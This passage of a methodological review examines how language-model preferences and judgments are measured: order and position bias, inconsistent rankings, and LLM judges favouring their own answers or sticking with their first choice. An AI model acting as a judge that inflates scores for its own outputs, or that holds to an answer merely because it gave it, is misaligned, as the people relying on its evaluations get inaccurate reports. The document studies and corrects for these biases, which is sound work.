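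Each model answered 960 prompts, which varied the horizon, the reward, the order, the labels and the description of the situation. For three of the models, the table gives the share of pairs on which the model made the same choice in both orders, with each figure based on 48 pairs.

| Time horizon | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 6 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |
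| 1 year | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 years | 6% | 100% | 94% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 98% | 73% |

At horizons of one to five years, Qwen, a small model with four billion parameters, almost always chose whichever option came first. Reversing the options therefore changed its choice on far more than the 50% of pairs that chance can account for. Indifference is also a poor explanation, because Qwen chose the later payment 96% of the time when there was no horizon. It seems unlikely that the larger sum and the deadline happened to cancel out, since the order effect was almost the same at every reward. If they were balanced at $100,000, the larger sum should have outweighed the deadline at $500,000. Qwen would have chosen the $20,000 every time if it had applied the deadline, and presumably the later payment if it had ignored the deadline.

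The labels had almost no effect on Qwen, which followed position whether the options were labelled a and b or x and y. Most other models were also nearly unaffected by the labels at six months and ten years, but several became less stable at horizons of one to five years.

With no horizon, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later payment every time that payment came second, but only 23% of the time when it came first. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call this pure order bias. But whenever Haiku made the same choice in both orders, it chose the later payment. This would fit a preference for the larger sum that a strong bias towards the second position usually overrode. With horizons of one to five years, Haiku was among the models that chose correctly at least 95% of the time, so its dependence on position did not extend to these closely related questions.

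### Inconsistent values without a tie to break

A model can also be inconsistent when it isn't choosing between lettered options. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences and asked for dollar amounts. In one prompt, the models had to give the most the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. In another, they saw two offers with prices and had to say how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive.

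The two kinds of answer should agree. Suppose a model's answers put the most the person would pay at $400 for flight X and $330 for flight Y. If X costs $350 and Y costs $300, X is worth $50 more than its price and Y is worth $30 more. The model's direct comparison of the offers should therefore be that Y would have to be $20 cheaper to match X.

Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and looked for the set of values that best reproduced its average answers. No single set of values fitted all of any model's answers, even after allowing for random variation. The average error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. On 41 of 48 pairs, Claude Opus 4.8's direct comparisons differed from its separate valuations by more than chance would explain.

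These results are evidence against a single dollar scale, but much weaker evidence against a stable ranking. The two methods clearly supported opposite choices on only one to six of the 48 pairs, depending on the model. A model could rank two flights the same way each time while giving inconsistent estimates of the difference between them. The models were also estimating what someone else would pay, and people give inconsistent answers on that task too.

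### Moral rankings that depend on order

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested rankings directly. They asked five models which of two short scenarios was morally worse. Each scenario violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being, which gives 21 pairs of principles to compare. The researchers used six sets of scenarios, from the most to the least severe, and showed the two scenarios in each pair in both orders. They read the probabilities of the two possible replies directly from the models, so sampling did not affect the results.

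Five models, six sets and two orders gave 60 groups of choices to test. In 36 of them, a single ranking matched the option the model favoured in every pair. Only eight fitted a ranking when the researchers required a probability of at least 0.9 on each pair. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the places where no ranking was possible, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set.

That last result may be less serious than it sounds, because one changed pair is usually enough to alter a ranking of seven principles. If each pair had an independent 9% chance of changing, about 86% of the rankings would change, which is close to the 87% that Wasson and colleagues found. Near-ties alone could produce such a rate, but they can't easily account for Grok 4.1 Fast's results on the fourth set. When the order was reversed, physical care fell from the worst violation to the second least bad,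 and 18 of the 21 pairs in the ranking switched order. For near-ties to explain this, Grok would have to have been almost indifferent among nearly all seven violations.

The study also gives reason for caution about averages. When the researchers averaged all 12 groups for each model, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking in any individual group.

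Averaging a model's choices over both option orders can create a ranking. Suppose that in one order the model favours X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each with a probability of 0.6. No ranking fits this cycle. In the other order, it favours X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z, each with a probability of 0.9. The averages are 0.75 for X over Y, 0.75 for Y over Z and 0.65 for X over Z, which gives the ranking X, Y, Z and hides the cycle. This weakens the argument from better fit in *Utility Engineering*. But Wasson and colleagues averaged over different scenarios as well as different orders, so their result doesn't show how often averaging the two orders of the same question creates a ranking.

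### One model with several rankings

A third possibility is that a model has several rankings and uses different ones on different runs. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, compare this to voting. Suppose a model uses the rankings X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y equally often. Each ranking is consistent, but over many runs the totals form a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each two thirds of the time.

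Chawla and colleagues had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the larger city and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers varied the order, wording and labels. In nearly all cases, a single ranking with the same kind of random noise on every item could not explain the choices. Significant inconsistencies remained within a single wording and order.

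Their test does not rule out the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering*, because that model allows some options to vary more than others. Suppose X has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 3, while Y and Z have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.3. X has the highest mean, but it beats Z only 69% of the time, while Y beats Z 99% of the time. The test would count this as a violation. Actual cycles are stronger evidence against the model, since in a Thurstonian model the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. GPT-OSS 20B produced a cycle when it chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

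To estimate the rankings, Chawla and colleagues fitted a model with up to five of them. On each run it draws one ranking k, then chooses item i over item j with probability:

α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) × s(θ_ik − θ_jk)

θ_ik is the score of item i in ranking k, s is the logistic function, and α_k is the probability of a coin toss. The researchers added the coin toss because models asked about hard ethical choices sometimes say they are picking at random. The mixture predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the self-driving car.

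The number of rankings varied widely. For the self-driving car, one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of almost five. Extra rankings do not always reflect different values. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 put Denver third in two rankings and 41st in the most common one, which looks like confusion about a fact. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that related errors across items could produce similar results, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

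Wasson and colleagues tested the same idea more strictly. Any ranking that puts X above Y and Y above Z must also put X above Z. Constraints like this limit the probabilities a mixture of rankings can produce, and only 13 of their 60 groups of choices satisfied all of them. The two results are compatible because a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking without describing them exactly. The two studies also tested different models.

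A mixture of rankings also can't explain Qwen's position-following by itself. The 50% limit still applies to a model that picks a ranking at random, unless the order of the options affects which ranking it picks.

### Tests that could separate the readings

| Test | Position breaks ties | No stable preference | Several rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make one option much better | Position-following fades | Position-following continues | Choices settle if all the rankings agree |
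| Offer "no preference" as an answer | The model uses it where position had decided | Its use also depends on the form of the question | The model has little reason to use it |
| Compare three or more options in both orders | The averages form a ranking | No ranking holds across orders and wordings | Cycles can appear |

The first test requires a measure of the preference gap that does not come from the pair being tested. Cash amounts are convenient because we can reasonably assume that more money is better. On this test, the results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 favour the tie-breaking reading. With no time horizon, both models chose the later payment every time at $300,000 and $500,000, whichever option came first. According to a calculation from the published percentages, each model changed its choice on four of the 16 pairs at $100,000 and on none of the 32 pairs with larger rewards.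 If each model's four changes had been spread at random over all 48 pairs, all four would have fallen at $100,000 only about 1% of the time.

The same test counts against tie-breaking for Qwen at horizons of one to five years. The results are also less clear for GPT-5.4 at 50 years, because the model changed its choice on 27% of pairs even though both payments would arrive in time and the later one was at least five times as large. So even with the same model, position can break ties in one part of a test and override a large difference in another.

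A model can produce a transitive ranking by following position alone. Suppose a tester always shows X before Y and Z, and Y before Z. A model that always picks the first option will then appear to rank them X, Y, Z, and reversing every pair will reverse that ranking. The tester should therefore check that the same ranking appears in both orders before treating it as a preference. A low rate of cycles in the averages is weaker evidence. The largest models in *Utility Engineering* produced cycles in fewer than 1% of triples, compared with the 25% that random choices would give. This suggests that they ranked most of the 500 outcomes consistently, but it is little evidence about the few pairs on which position decided the reply.

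### Why an unused "no preference" option proves little

The most direct test seems to be offering "no preference" as an option, so that an indifferent model doesn't have to break the tie by position. The test works only if models give neutral answers when they should, and evidence from fact-checking suggests that they often don't.

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied judges that could label a claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. The prompt explained when to use the "conflicting" label, told the judges not to reduce such cases to one side, and gave three examples. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, a panel of three judges still called 18.7% supported or refuted. Four newer judges working alone did so on 21.3% to 48.0%. The judges also chose a side at similar rates when the evidence was insufficient.

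The judges had sometimes detected the conflict and still chosen a side. When Xu asked in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was materially two-sided, two judges answered yes for about two thirds of the conflicting claims on which they had chosen a side, and for fewer than 12% of the claims on which choosing a side had been correct. No one has independently checked the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so the exact error rates are uncertain, but the contrast between a judge's two answers doesn't depend entirely on those labels.

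Conflicting evidence about a claim differs from indifference between two options, but the result still makes the second test one-sided. If a model answers "no preference" on the pairs where it had followed position, and rarely elsewhere, that is good evidence of indifference, but a model that keeps choosing A may still be indifferent. In the advertising study by Ai and colleagues, for example, the judges rarely declared ties on overall preference, even though many of their choices changed when the order was swapped. That pattern could equally reflect indifference combined with a reluctance to give neutral answers, or the lack of a stable preference.

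Replies outside the permitted answers are even less informative. In the moral comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Flash never had more than a 0.074% probability of replying with a word such as "Both" or "Neither", but the prompt had told it to respond only with a number.

A tester can find out how readily a model uses the neutral answer by including pairs of options that are equivalent but worded differently, along with pairs in which one option is clearly better. If the model chooses one option in most of the equivalent pairs, its failure to say "no preference" elsewhere is weak evidence that it has a preference. The tester can also use Xu's method and ask, in a separate conversation, whether the difference between the two options is large enough to matter.

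## How can self-preference be separated from order, quality and uncertainty?

A judge may keep choosing its own answers without favouring them, because they appeared in the position it prefers, because they were better, or because it was guessing. Each explanation needs its own control. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for all three in a set of earlier experiments, and about half of the results still showed self-preference, though it was usually much weaker.

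### When the judge's own answer comes first

Suppose a tester always shows the judge's own answer first. In the logistic model of content and position, a judge with a position bias of b = 1.5 picks the first of two equally good answers with probability s(1.5) ≈ 0.82, so it would choose its own answer 82% of the time even with no self-preference. If its own answer always came second, the judge would choose it 18% of the time. Showing every comparison in both orders equally often (counterbalancing) brings the average to 50%.

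Counterbalancing removes this false signal, but averaging over the two orders can also understate a real preference. Suppose the judge has a self-preference of d = 0.5 and the two answers are equally good. It would pick its own answer 62% of the time without a position bias, 57% with b = 1.5 and 52% with b = 3. Two judges with equal self-preference can therefore get different scores if one has a stronger position bias.

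### When the judge's own answer is better

A better answer deserves more than half of the votes, so a counterbalanced win rate above 50% proves little. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore subtract the win rate that outside judges give to the same answers:

self-preference = win rate according to the judge − win rate according to outside judges

An oracle label is a separate judgment of which response is better, and it can come from outside models, people or a checkable solution. Chen and colleagues combined the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a 52.3% win rate against those of Llama 3.1 70B, while the outside judges gave them 54.5%. Qwen had therefore slightly underrated its own answers, although without the outside verdict its 52.3% could look like mild self-preference.

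This difference mixes two kinds of error that push in opposite directions, as a formula from Roytburg and colleagues makes clear:

difference = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − r)

Here a is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, u is the share of votes it gives its own answer when that answer is worse, and r is the share it gives its own answer when that answer is better. Suppose the judge's answer is better in 60% of comparisons, and the judge votes wrongly 20% of the time both when its answer is better and when it is worse. The difference is 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.04, so the judge seems biased against itself even though its error rate is the same in both cases. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on u, which they call illegitimate self-preference.

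Measuring u depends more on the labels being correct. On 100 AlpacaEval comparisons, Chen and colleagues' outside judges gave the stronger of two models a 66% win rate and human annotators gave it 63%, but the two sets of verdicts matched on only 74 comparisons. Such mismatches largely cancel in a win rate but not in u, because the tester has to identify the particular comparisons that the judge's answer lost. If a quarter of the supposed losses were really wins, a judge that never made a mistake would still have a u of 25%.

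### When the judge is guessing

A judge that cannot tell which answer is better will pick its own about half the time. In Chen and colleagues' test, the tiny model Qwen2.5-0.5B had a self-preference score of 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B. Choosing at random would produce the same score if the outside judges preferred Qwen's answers about 8% of the time. Roytburg and colleagues reused these data and found that Qwen2.5-0.5B gave 49.8% of the vote to its own answers when they were worse, almost exactly the 50% expected by chance.

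To correct for guessing, they measure how the judge treats equally bad answers that it did not write. They call this the evaluator quality baseline, and it has four steps:

1. Select the questions on which the judge's own answer loses to a reference answer from another model, according to the oracle label.
2. Show the judge these two answers in both orders and average the probability that it picks its own.
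3. Replace the judge's answer with one from a third model that also loses to the same reference answer, and ask again. If there are several such substitutes, average over them.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first and average the differences over all the questions.

For each question, the calculation is:

excess = P(own answer over reference) − P(substitute over reference)

In the second comparison, a substitute replaces the judge's own answer, so self-preference cannot affect the result. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own worse answers 37.6% of the vote, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave the substitutes, which implies that the substitutes received 32.7%. Qwen would therefore have made most of these mistakes whoever had written the worse answer.

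The table gives six of the results. The substitutes' share is the own share minus the excess.

| Judge | Test | Vote for own worse answers | Vote for substitutes | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
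| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |

Gemma 2 9B voted for its own worse answers less often than Qwen2.5-0.5B did, but it showed far more self-preference because it usually rejected bad answers from other models. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B was harder on its own wrong answers than on other models'. The figure for Qwen2.5-72B on the mathematics test MATH-500 is based on only 20 examples. Nearly all the judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are more useful as a test of the method than as a guide to current models.

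### How much self-preference is left?

According to the body of the paper, uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving only 10.4%. The abstract is easy to misread as saying the opposite. It reports that 51% of earlier findings remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which sounds as if those findings contain most of the self-preference.

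The results table supports the second reading. Of its 54 combinations of judge and dataset, 28 (52%) still show a significant excess. The excess is zero or negative in 21 combinations (39%), although the figure in the text is 44%. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval also differs, falling from 49% to 3.2% in the text and from 39.1% to 6.8% in the table.

A recalculation shows that the 89.6% average relative reduction covers 50 of the 54 combinations and leaves out the four on news summaries. Including those four raises the average to 93.5%. Both averages include reductions of more than 100%, which occur when the excess is negative, such as 167% for Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU. Capping each reduction at 100% lowers the average over the 50 combinations to 85%.

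The excess in percentage points is a better measure of how much authorship matters than the percentage reduction. Even a correct percentage can mislead, because it compares the excess with all the judge's errors in its own favour. Qwen2.5-72B's rate on MATH-500 fell by 63%, but if the remaining excess were 20 points, the bias would still be serious.

### Are the substitutes really equally bad?

An oracle label shows only that both answers lose to the reference, so the judge's answer might still be much worse than the substitute. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by comparing each judge's win rate with that of the models that supplied its substitutes. The correlation was 0.85, so the substitutes were similar in strength to the judges' own answers on average.

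The match is less convincing for news summaries, where GPT-4's excess was −17.8 points on one dataset and −22.8 on the other. The substitutes for its summaries came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all released after GPT-4. If these models wrote better summaries, GPT-4 may have preferred the substitutes for that reason, even on articles where both its own summary and the substitute were worse than the reference.

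On questions with a correct answer, a judge that thinks the answer is C will prefer its own argument for C to a substitute that argues for D. To remove this effect, Roytburg and colleagues kept only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The excess, averaged over mathematics, coding and MMLU, was then 13.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. Agreement with the final answer cannot explain these results, so the three judges must have favoured something else in their own responses, perhaps the reasoning or the style.

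Asking the judge to reason before its verdict did not reliably reduce self-preference. Llama 3.3 70B's excess on MMLU was 9.7 points with written reasoning and 23.3 without it, but Qwen2.5-14B's excess on MATH-500 was 18.4 points with reasoning and −2.8 without. The number of examples also differed considerably between the two conditions, so reasoning may not account for the whole change.

### The same answer before different judges

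Another way to control for quality is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions that physicians had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, without names and in random order. The main measure compares the ranks that one answer received:

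rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive value means the model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did. The average was +1.22 positions, and all eight models had positive values. The table shows five of the models. Its two middle columns are calculated from the published win rates and average ranks.

| Judge | Own answer beats another | Average rank from its own model | Average rank from the others | Rank bias |
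|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

The other judges also ranked Claude Opus 5's answers near the top, and they ranked the two Qwen models' answers even lower than the Qwen models did. Without that comparison, the win rates would make Opus look like the most biased judge and the Qwen models look unbiased.

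Rank bias can understate a model's preference for its own answers when other judges already rank those answers highly. The other judges gave Opus's answers an average rank of 2.0, so its rank bias could not have been above about 1.0. Its actual rank bias was +0.97, close to that maximum, so Opus may prefer its own answers as strongly as Sol does.

Guessing can also produce a positive rank bias. A judge that ranked the answers at random would rank its own answer 4.5 on average. If the other judges ranked that answer at 7.0, the random judge would have a rank bias of +2.5. The small values for the two Qwen models could therefore come from inaccurate judging. Random ranking would give Sol a bias of only about +0.2, so inaccurate judging could not explain its result.

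The study can't rule out that Sol judged its own answers correctly. The physicians' review is incomplete, so there are no oracle labels yet. Sol may also apply the same standards when it judges as when it writes. If those standards favor cautious, thorough medical answers, for example, Sol would produce such answers and also rate them highly, whoever wrote them. Ansari and colleagues found that the judges generally ranked longer answers higher, by about 1.3 places for each doubling in length.

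### Comparing judges from different families

Awuni and colleagues varied the judge in the same way in their study of family preference. Each of their four judges compared answers from all four families, but never answers it had written. An answer received one point if it won in both orders and half a point if the two orders gave different winners. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers an average of 0.620 points and other families' answers 0.460, a gap of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 0.497 and other families' answers 0.501, a gap of −0.004.

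These gaps suggest that Qwen is biased and Yi is not, but they mostly measure how good each family's answers were. The other three judges also liked Qwen's answers, giving them 0.544, and gave Yi's only 0.421. When the comparison is between judges of the same family's answers, both families come out at +0.076:

- Qwen: 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076
- Yi: 0.497 − 0.421 = 0.076

As in the medical study, guessing could explain the result for the weaker family. A Yi judge that guessed at random would give Yi answers 0.5 points on average and show a lift of 0.079, almost exactly what Awuni and colleagues found. A Qwen judge that guessed would show a lift of −0.044, so guessing cannot explain Qwen's result. The average lift over all four families was 0.067, but it would be only 0.017 if each judge in turn guessed while the others judged as they did in the study.

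Familiarity may partly explain the remaining preference. Text from the judges' own family was easier for them to predict, with each token getting roughly twice the probability they gave to tokens from other families. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for predictability, the estimated family effect fell by 61%. This doesn't prove that judges prefer text because it is predictable, since a shared style could make text both easier to predict and more likely to be preferred.

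### Do judges need to know who wrote the answer?

The medical judges showed rank bias in the main test even though the names of the models that wrote the answers were hidden. When Ansari and colleagues added the true names on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. However, a true name always appears with text by the model it names, so a test that uses only true names cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the text.

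Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, solved this with false labels. They also removed differences in writing style by having each of ten models pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 prewritten sentences. Each model did this 30 times, and the models then scored the resulting 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence.

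Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than those of other models, while Qwen3.6-35B scored its own 0.90 points lower. Most judges rated Kimi's selections highly, so quality can explain much of its gap. After adjustment for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference among eight judges was 0.003 points. Adding two judges that gave nearly all selections similar scores raised the average to 0.18 points, but it was not significant across all ten judges in an analysis that let the effect vary by judge. That analysis also found large differences between judges, so some may favour their own selections and others may underrate their own, even if the average is near zero.

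In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own selections with selections by other models that the judge had scored about equally. They then presented every selection twice, labeled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of another language model, so each label was true half the time.

| Actual source | Average score with "own" label | Average score with "other" label |
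|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, and the actual source made almost no difference. Six of the ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, than they gave without labels. In a smaller test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores.

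The two studies disagree about the effect of telling a judge who the author is. One possible reason is that Chae and colleagues told the judge that the work was its own, whereas Ansari and colleagues gave the model's name, which a model may not recognize as its own. Ansari's medical judges also ranked eight answers side by side, while Chae's judges scored one selection at a time, so they had less to compare it with.

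### Recognising one's own writing

The idea that judges recognise their own text comes from an influential 2024 paper by Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They tested models such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on news summaries and found that the models better at identifying their own summaries also favoured them more. In their reproduction, Roytburg and colleagues got negative results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which cast doubt on how much self-preference the original experiments had measured. Their choice of substitutes leaves some doubt about the reproduction too.

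*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) measured how self-recognition relates to self-preference on reading-comprehension questions with known answers. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, the correlation between recognising its own answer and preferring it was 0.63. This correlation alone is weak evidence that recognition causes the preference, because a judge that doesn't know which answer it wrote may pick the one it agrees with as its own, and prefer that answer for the same reason.

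Their experiments with changed wording are stronger evidence. Replacing two words in a judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise the answer as its own, and less likely to choose it when it was wrong. The same changes had a smaller effect on judges that had written neither answer, so a loss of quality is unlikely to be the main reason for the change.

Mahbub and Feng then removed style differences by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. With similar wording on both sides, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with, which was its own wrong one. Rewording cannot remove that kind of preference. Whether it should count as self-preference is also doubtful, because a judge might defend the same wrong answer just as firmly if another model had given it.

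The larger models seemed more prone to choosing their own wrong answers. Uncertainty could again explain this, since a strong model gets mainly the hard questions wrong. Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline to the same kind of test and found an excess of 6.5 points for Llama 4 Scout, compared with −6.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and −7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 4 Scout therefore showed some self-preference, but far less than the 35.3% of the vote it gave its own wrong answers.

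### What is lost when order changes the verdict

In the study by Awuni and colleagues, 55.4% of verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. The study gave each answer in these pairs half a point, so the pairs added nothing to the measured preference for either family. This scoring removes the effect of position bias, but it also hides any mild preference the judge has for its own family on pairs where position decides the verdict.

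When Awuni and colleagues looked only at pairs with the same winner in both orders, the family preference rose from 0.067 to 0.211. They warn against treating the higher figure as a correction. These pairs made up 44.6% of the total, so if the rest had shown no family preference, the overall figure would have been about 0.094. The actual figure is lower, partly because keeping only these pairs changes how much each judge counts. Qwen kept its verdict far more often than Gemma, so it has much more influence on the higher figure.

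Keeping only consistent verdicts can also exaggerate a preference, because a small advantage in each call becomes a larger one when an answer has to win both. The judge with d = 0.5 and b = 1.5 would pick its own answer 62% of the time if it had no position bias. Averaging the two orders lowers that figure to 57%, while counting only the comparisons where the same answer wins twice raises it to 73%.

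Mahbub and Feng selected verdicts this way, discarding every one that changed with the option order. Weaker judges lost more of their verdicts, so each judge's results come from a somewhat different set of questions. Some of the difference between strong and weak judges may therefore come from which questions were left.

Discarding inconsistent verdicts may not remove the order problem either. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and dropped the items on which a judge's verdict depended on order. They report that order bias still obscured their results, and recommend that future studies have judges score each answer separately. Separate scoring avoids order effects between two answers, but makes the result depend on how strictly each judge scores. In the medical study, which used a scale from 0 to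 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but still ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers.

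## Does a model stand by a choice because it made it?

A model acting as a judge may prefer an answer because it wrote that answer, but it may also keep a verdict because it has already given one. To detect the second effect, the tester has to ask again after the model has chosen. Asking again in the same conversation differs from a rerun because the input now includes the model's first answer.

The formula for rerun disagreement doesn't apply here because the two answers are not independent. If a model repeats whatever answer it sees in the conversation, a tester could mistake the repetition for a firm judgement. If the model instead takes any follow-up question as a hint that it was wrong, its judgement will seem less steady than it is.

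In experiments, models have kept answers they would otherwise have changed, but they have also dropped correct answers when shown an argument for a wrong one.

### Showing or hiding the first answer

People remember what they have chosen, so psychologists can't easily find out what someone would have decided without that memory. A language model's only record of its first answer is the text of the conversation, and a tester can delete it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, did this with Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google. The test had four steps:

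1. Gemma chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers recorded its answer and the probability it gave to each letter.
2. They repeated the question along with Gemma's first reply. In half of the conditions, they replaced the letter in that reply with "xx".
3. They told Gemma that another language model had answered the question, and gave that model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. Its answer agreed with Gemma's, disagreed with it or was also "xx". The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could choose its answer and accuracy freely.
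4. They asked for a final answer and said that Gemma could change its original one.

Gemma answered 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations, at temperature one. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. A preference for its own writing can't explain the gap, because Gemma hadn't written either of the two latitudes it chose between.

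The researchers also measured Gemma's confidence in its first answer at both stages. They calculated it by applying a softmax to the logits of the two letters, with a temperature of 3.3, which best matched confidence to accuracy on 40,000 other questions. They sampled the answers at a temperature of 1, so an answer with a confidence of only 0.77 would come up in about 98% of identical runs.

| Advice | Changed, first answer hidden | Changed, first answer visible | Final confidence against the ideal, hidden | Final confidence against the ideal, visible |
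|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | close to 0% | 0% | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.30 | +0.09 |

(The 12% follows from the published averages.)

The top row is the cleanest comparison. With no advice and no visible answer, Gemma had no new information, so the 12% is a baseline for changes caused by random sampling and the different wording of the second prompt. When its first answer was visible, Gemma made no changes over 12,000 calls. The overall 13.1% comes entirely from cases in which the adviser disagreed.

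With no advice, a model's confidence should ideally not change. Gemma's confidence stayed the same on average when its initial answer was hidden, but rose by 0.21 when the answer was visible. An earlier answer can be useful evidence, since a majority vote over several runs is often more accurate than a single run. But Gemma's initial confidence already roughly matched its accuracy, and seeing the answer again did not make Gemma more likely to be right.

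Three other models showed the same effect. Averaged over all kinds of advice, hiding the first answer raised the rate of changed answers by 16.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B, 15.3 for GPT-4o and 24.5 for o1-preview. The researchers tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on only 150 questions per condition. All three models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models.

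GPT-4o's results also show a weakness in the baseline. With its answer hidden and no advice, it changed 35.2% of its answers, compared with 0.7% when it could see them. Many of the changes could be chance, because the questions were hard and the two latitudes in each differed by only about 6%. But GPT-4o's average confidence in its first answers also fell by about 0.15, so the new wording may have made it less likely to repeat them. Sending the original prompt again unchanged would show how much of the 35.2% was chance.

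### Does it matter whose answer it was?

Gemma might have kept its visible answers by copying the letter without processing the question again. To check, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even, a task chosen because Gemma would almost always get it right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible. So it was not just copying, at least when the mistake was obvious. This is weaker evidence about close questions, where copying and reconsidering would often produce the same answer.

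Another possibility is that Gemma relies more on text in the prompt than on facts it learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed 400 of their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were in the prompt just as a visible first answer was. Gemma still changed its answer more often when its first answer was hidden (33.2% of cases) than when it was visible (17.2%).

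The gap disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues attributed the first answer to a different language model of similar size. Gemma then changed its answer in 31.3% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. If the first answer had worked as a useful second opinion, it should have kept some influence under the other model's name. The researchers conclude that the bias depends on the answer being the model's own.

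The control prompt also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which Gemma did not get about its own answers. That warning could account for some of the lost influence. Adding the same warning to Gemma's own answers would show whether it does.

### How far should advice move the model?

Bayes' rule gives the correct response to advice if the adviser's errors are independent of the model's. Suppose the model has a confidence of c in its answer, and an adviser with an accuracy of a picks the other option. Then:

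new confidence = c(1 − a) / (c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a)

For c = 0.8 and a = 0.7, the new confidence is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 0.63, so the model should be less sure but keep its answer. If the adviser agrees instead, a and 1 − a swap in the formula, and confidence rises to about 0.90.

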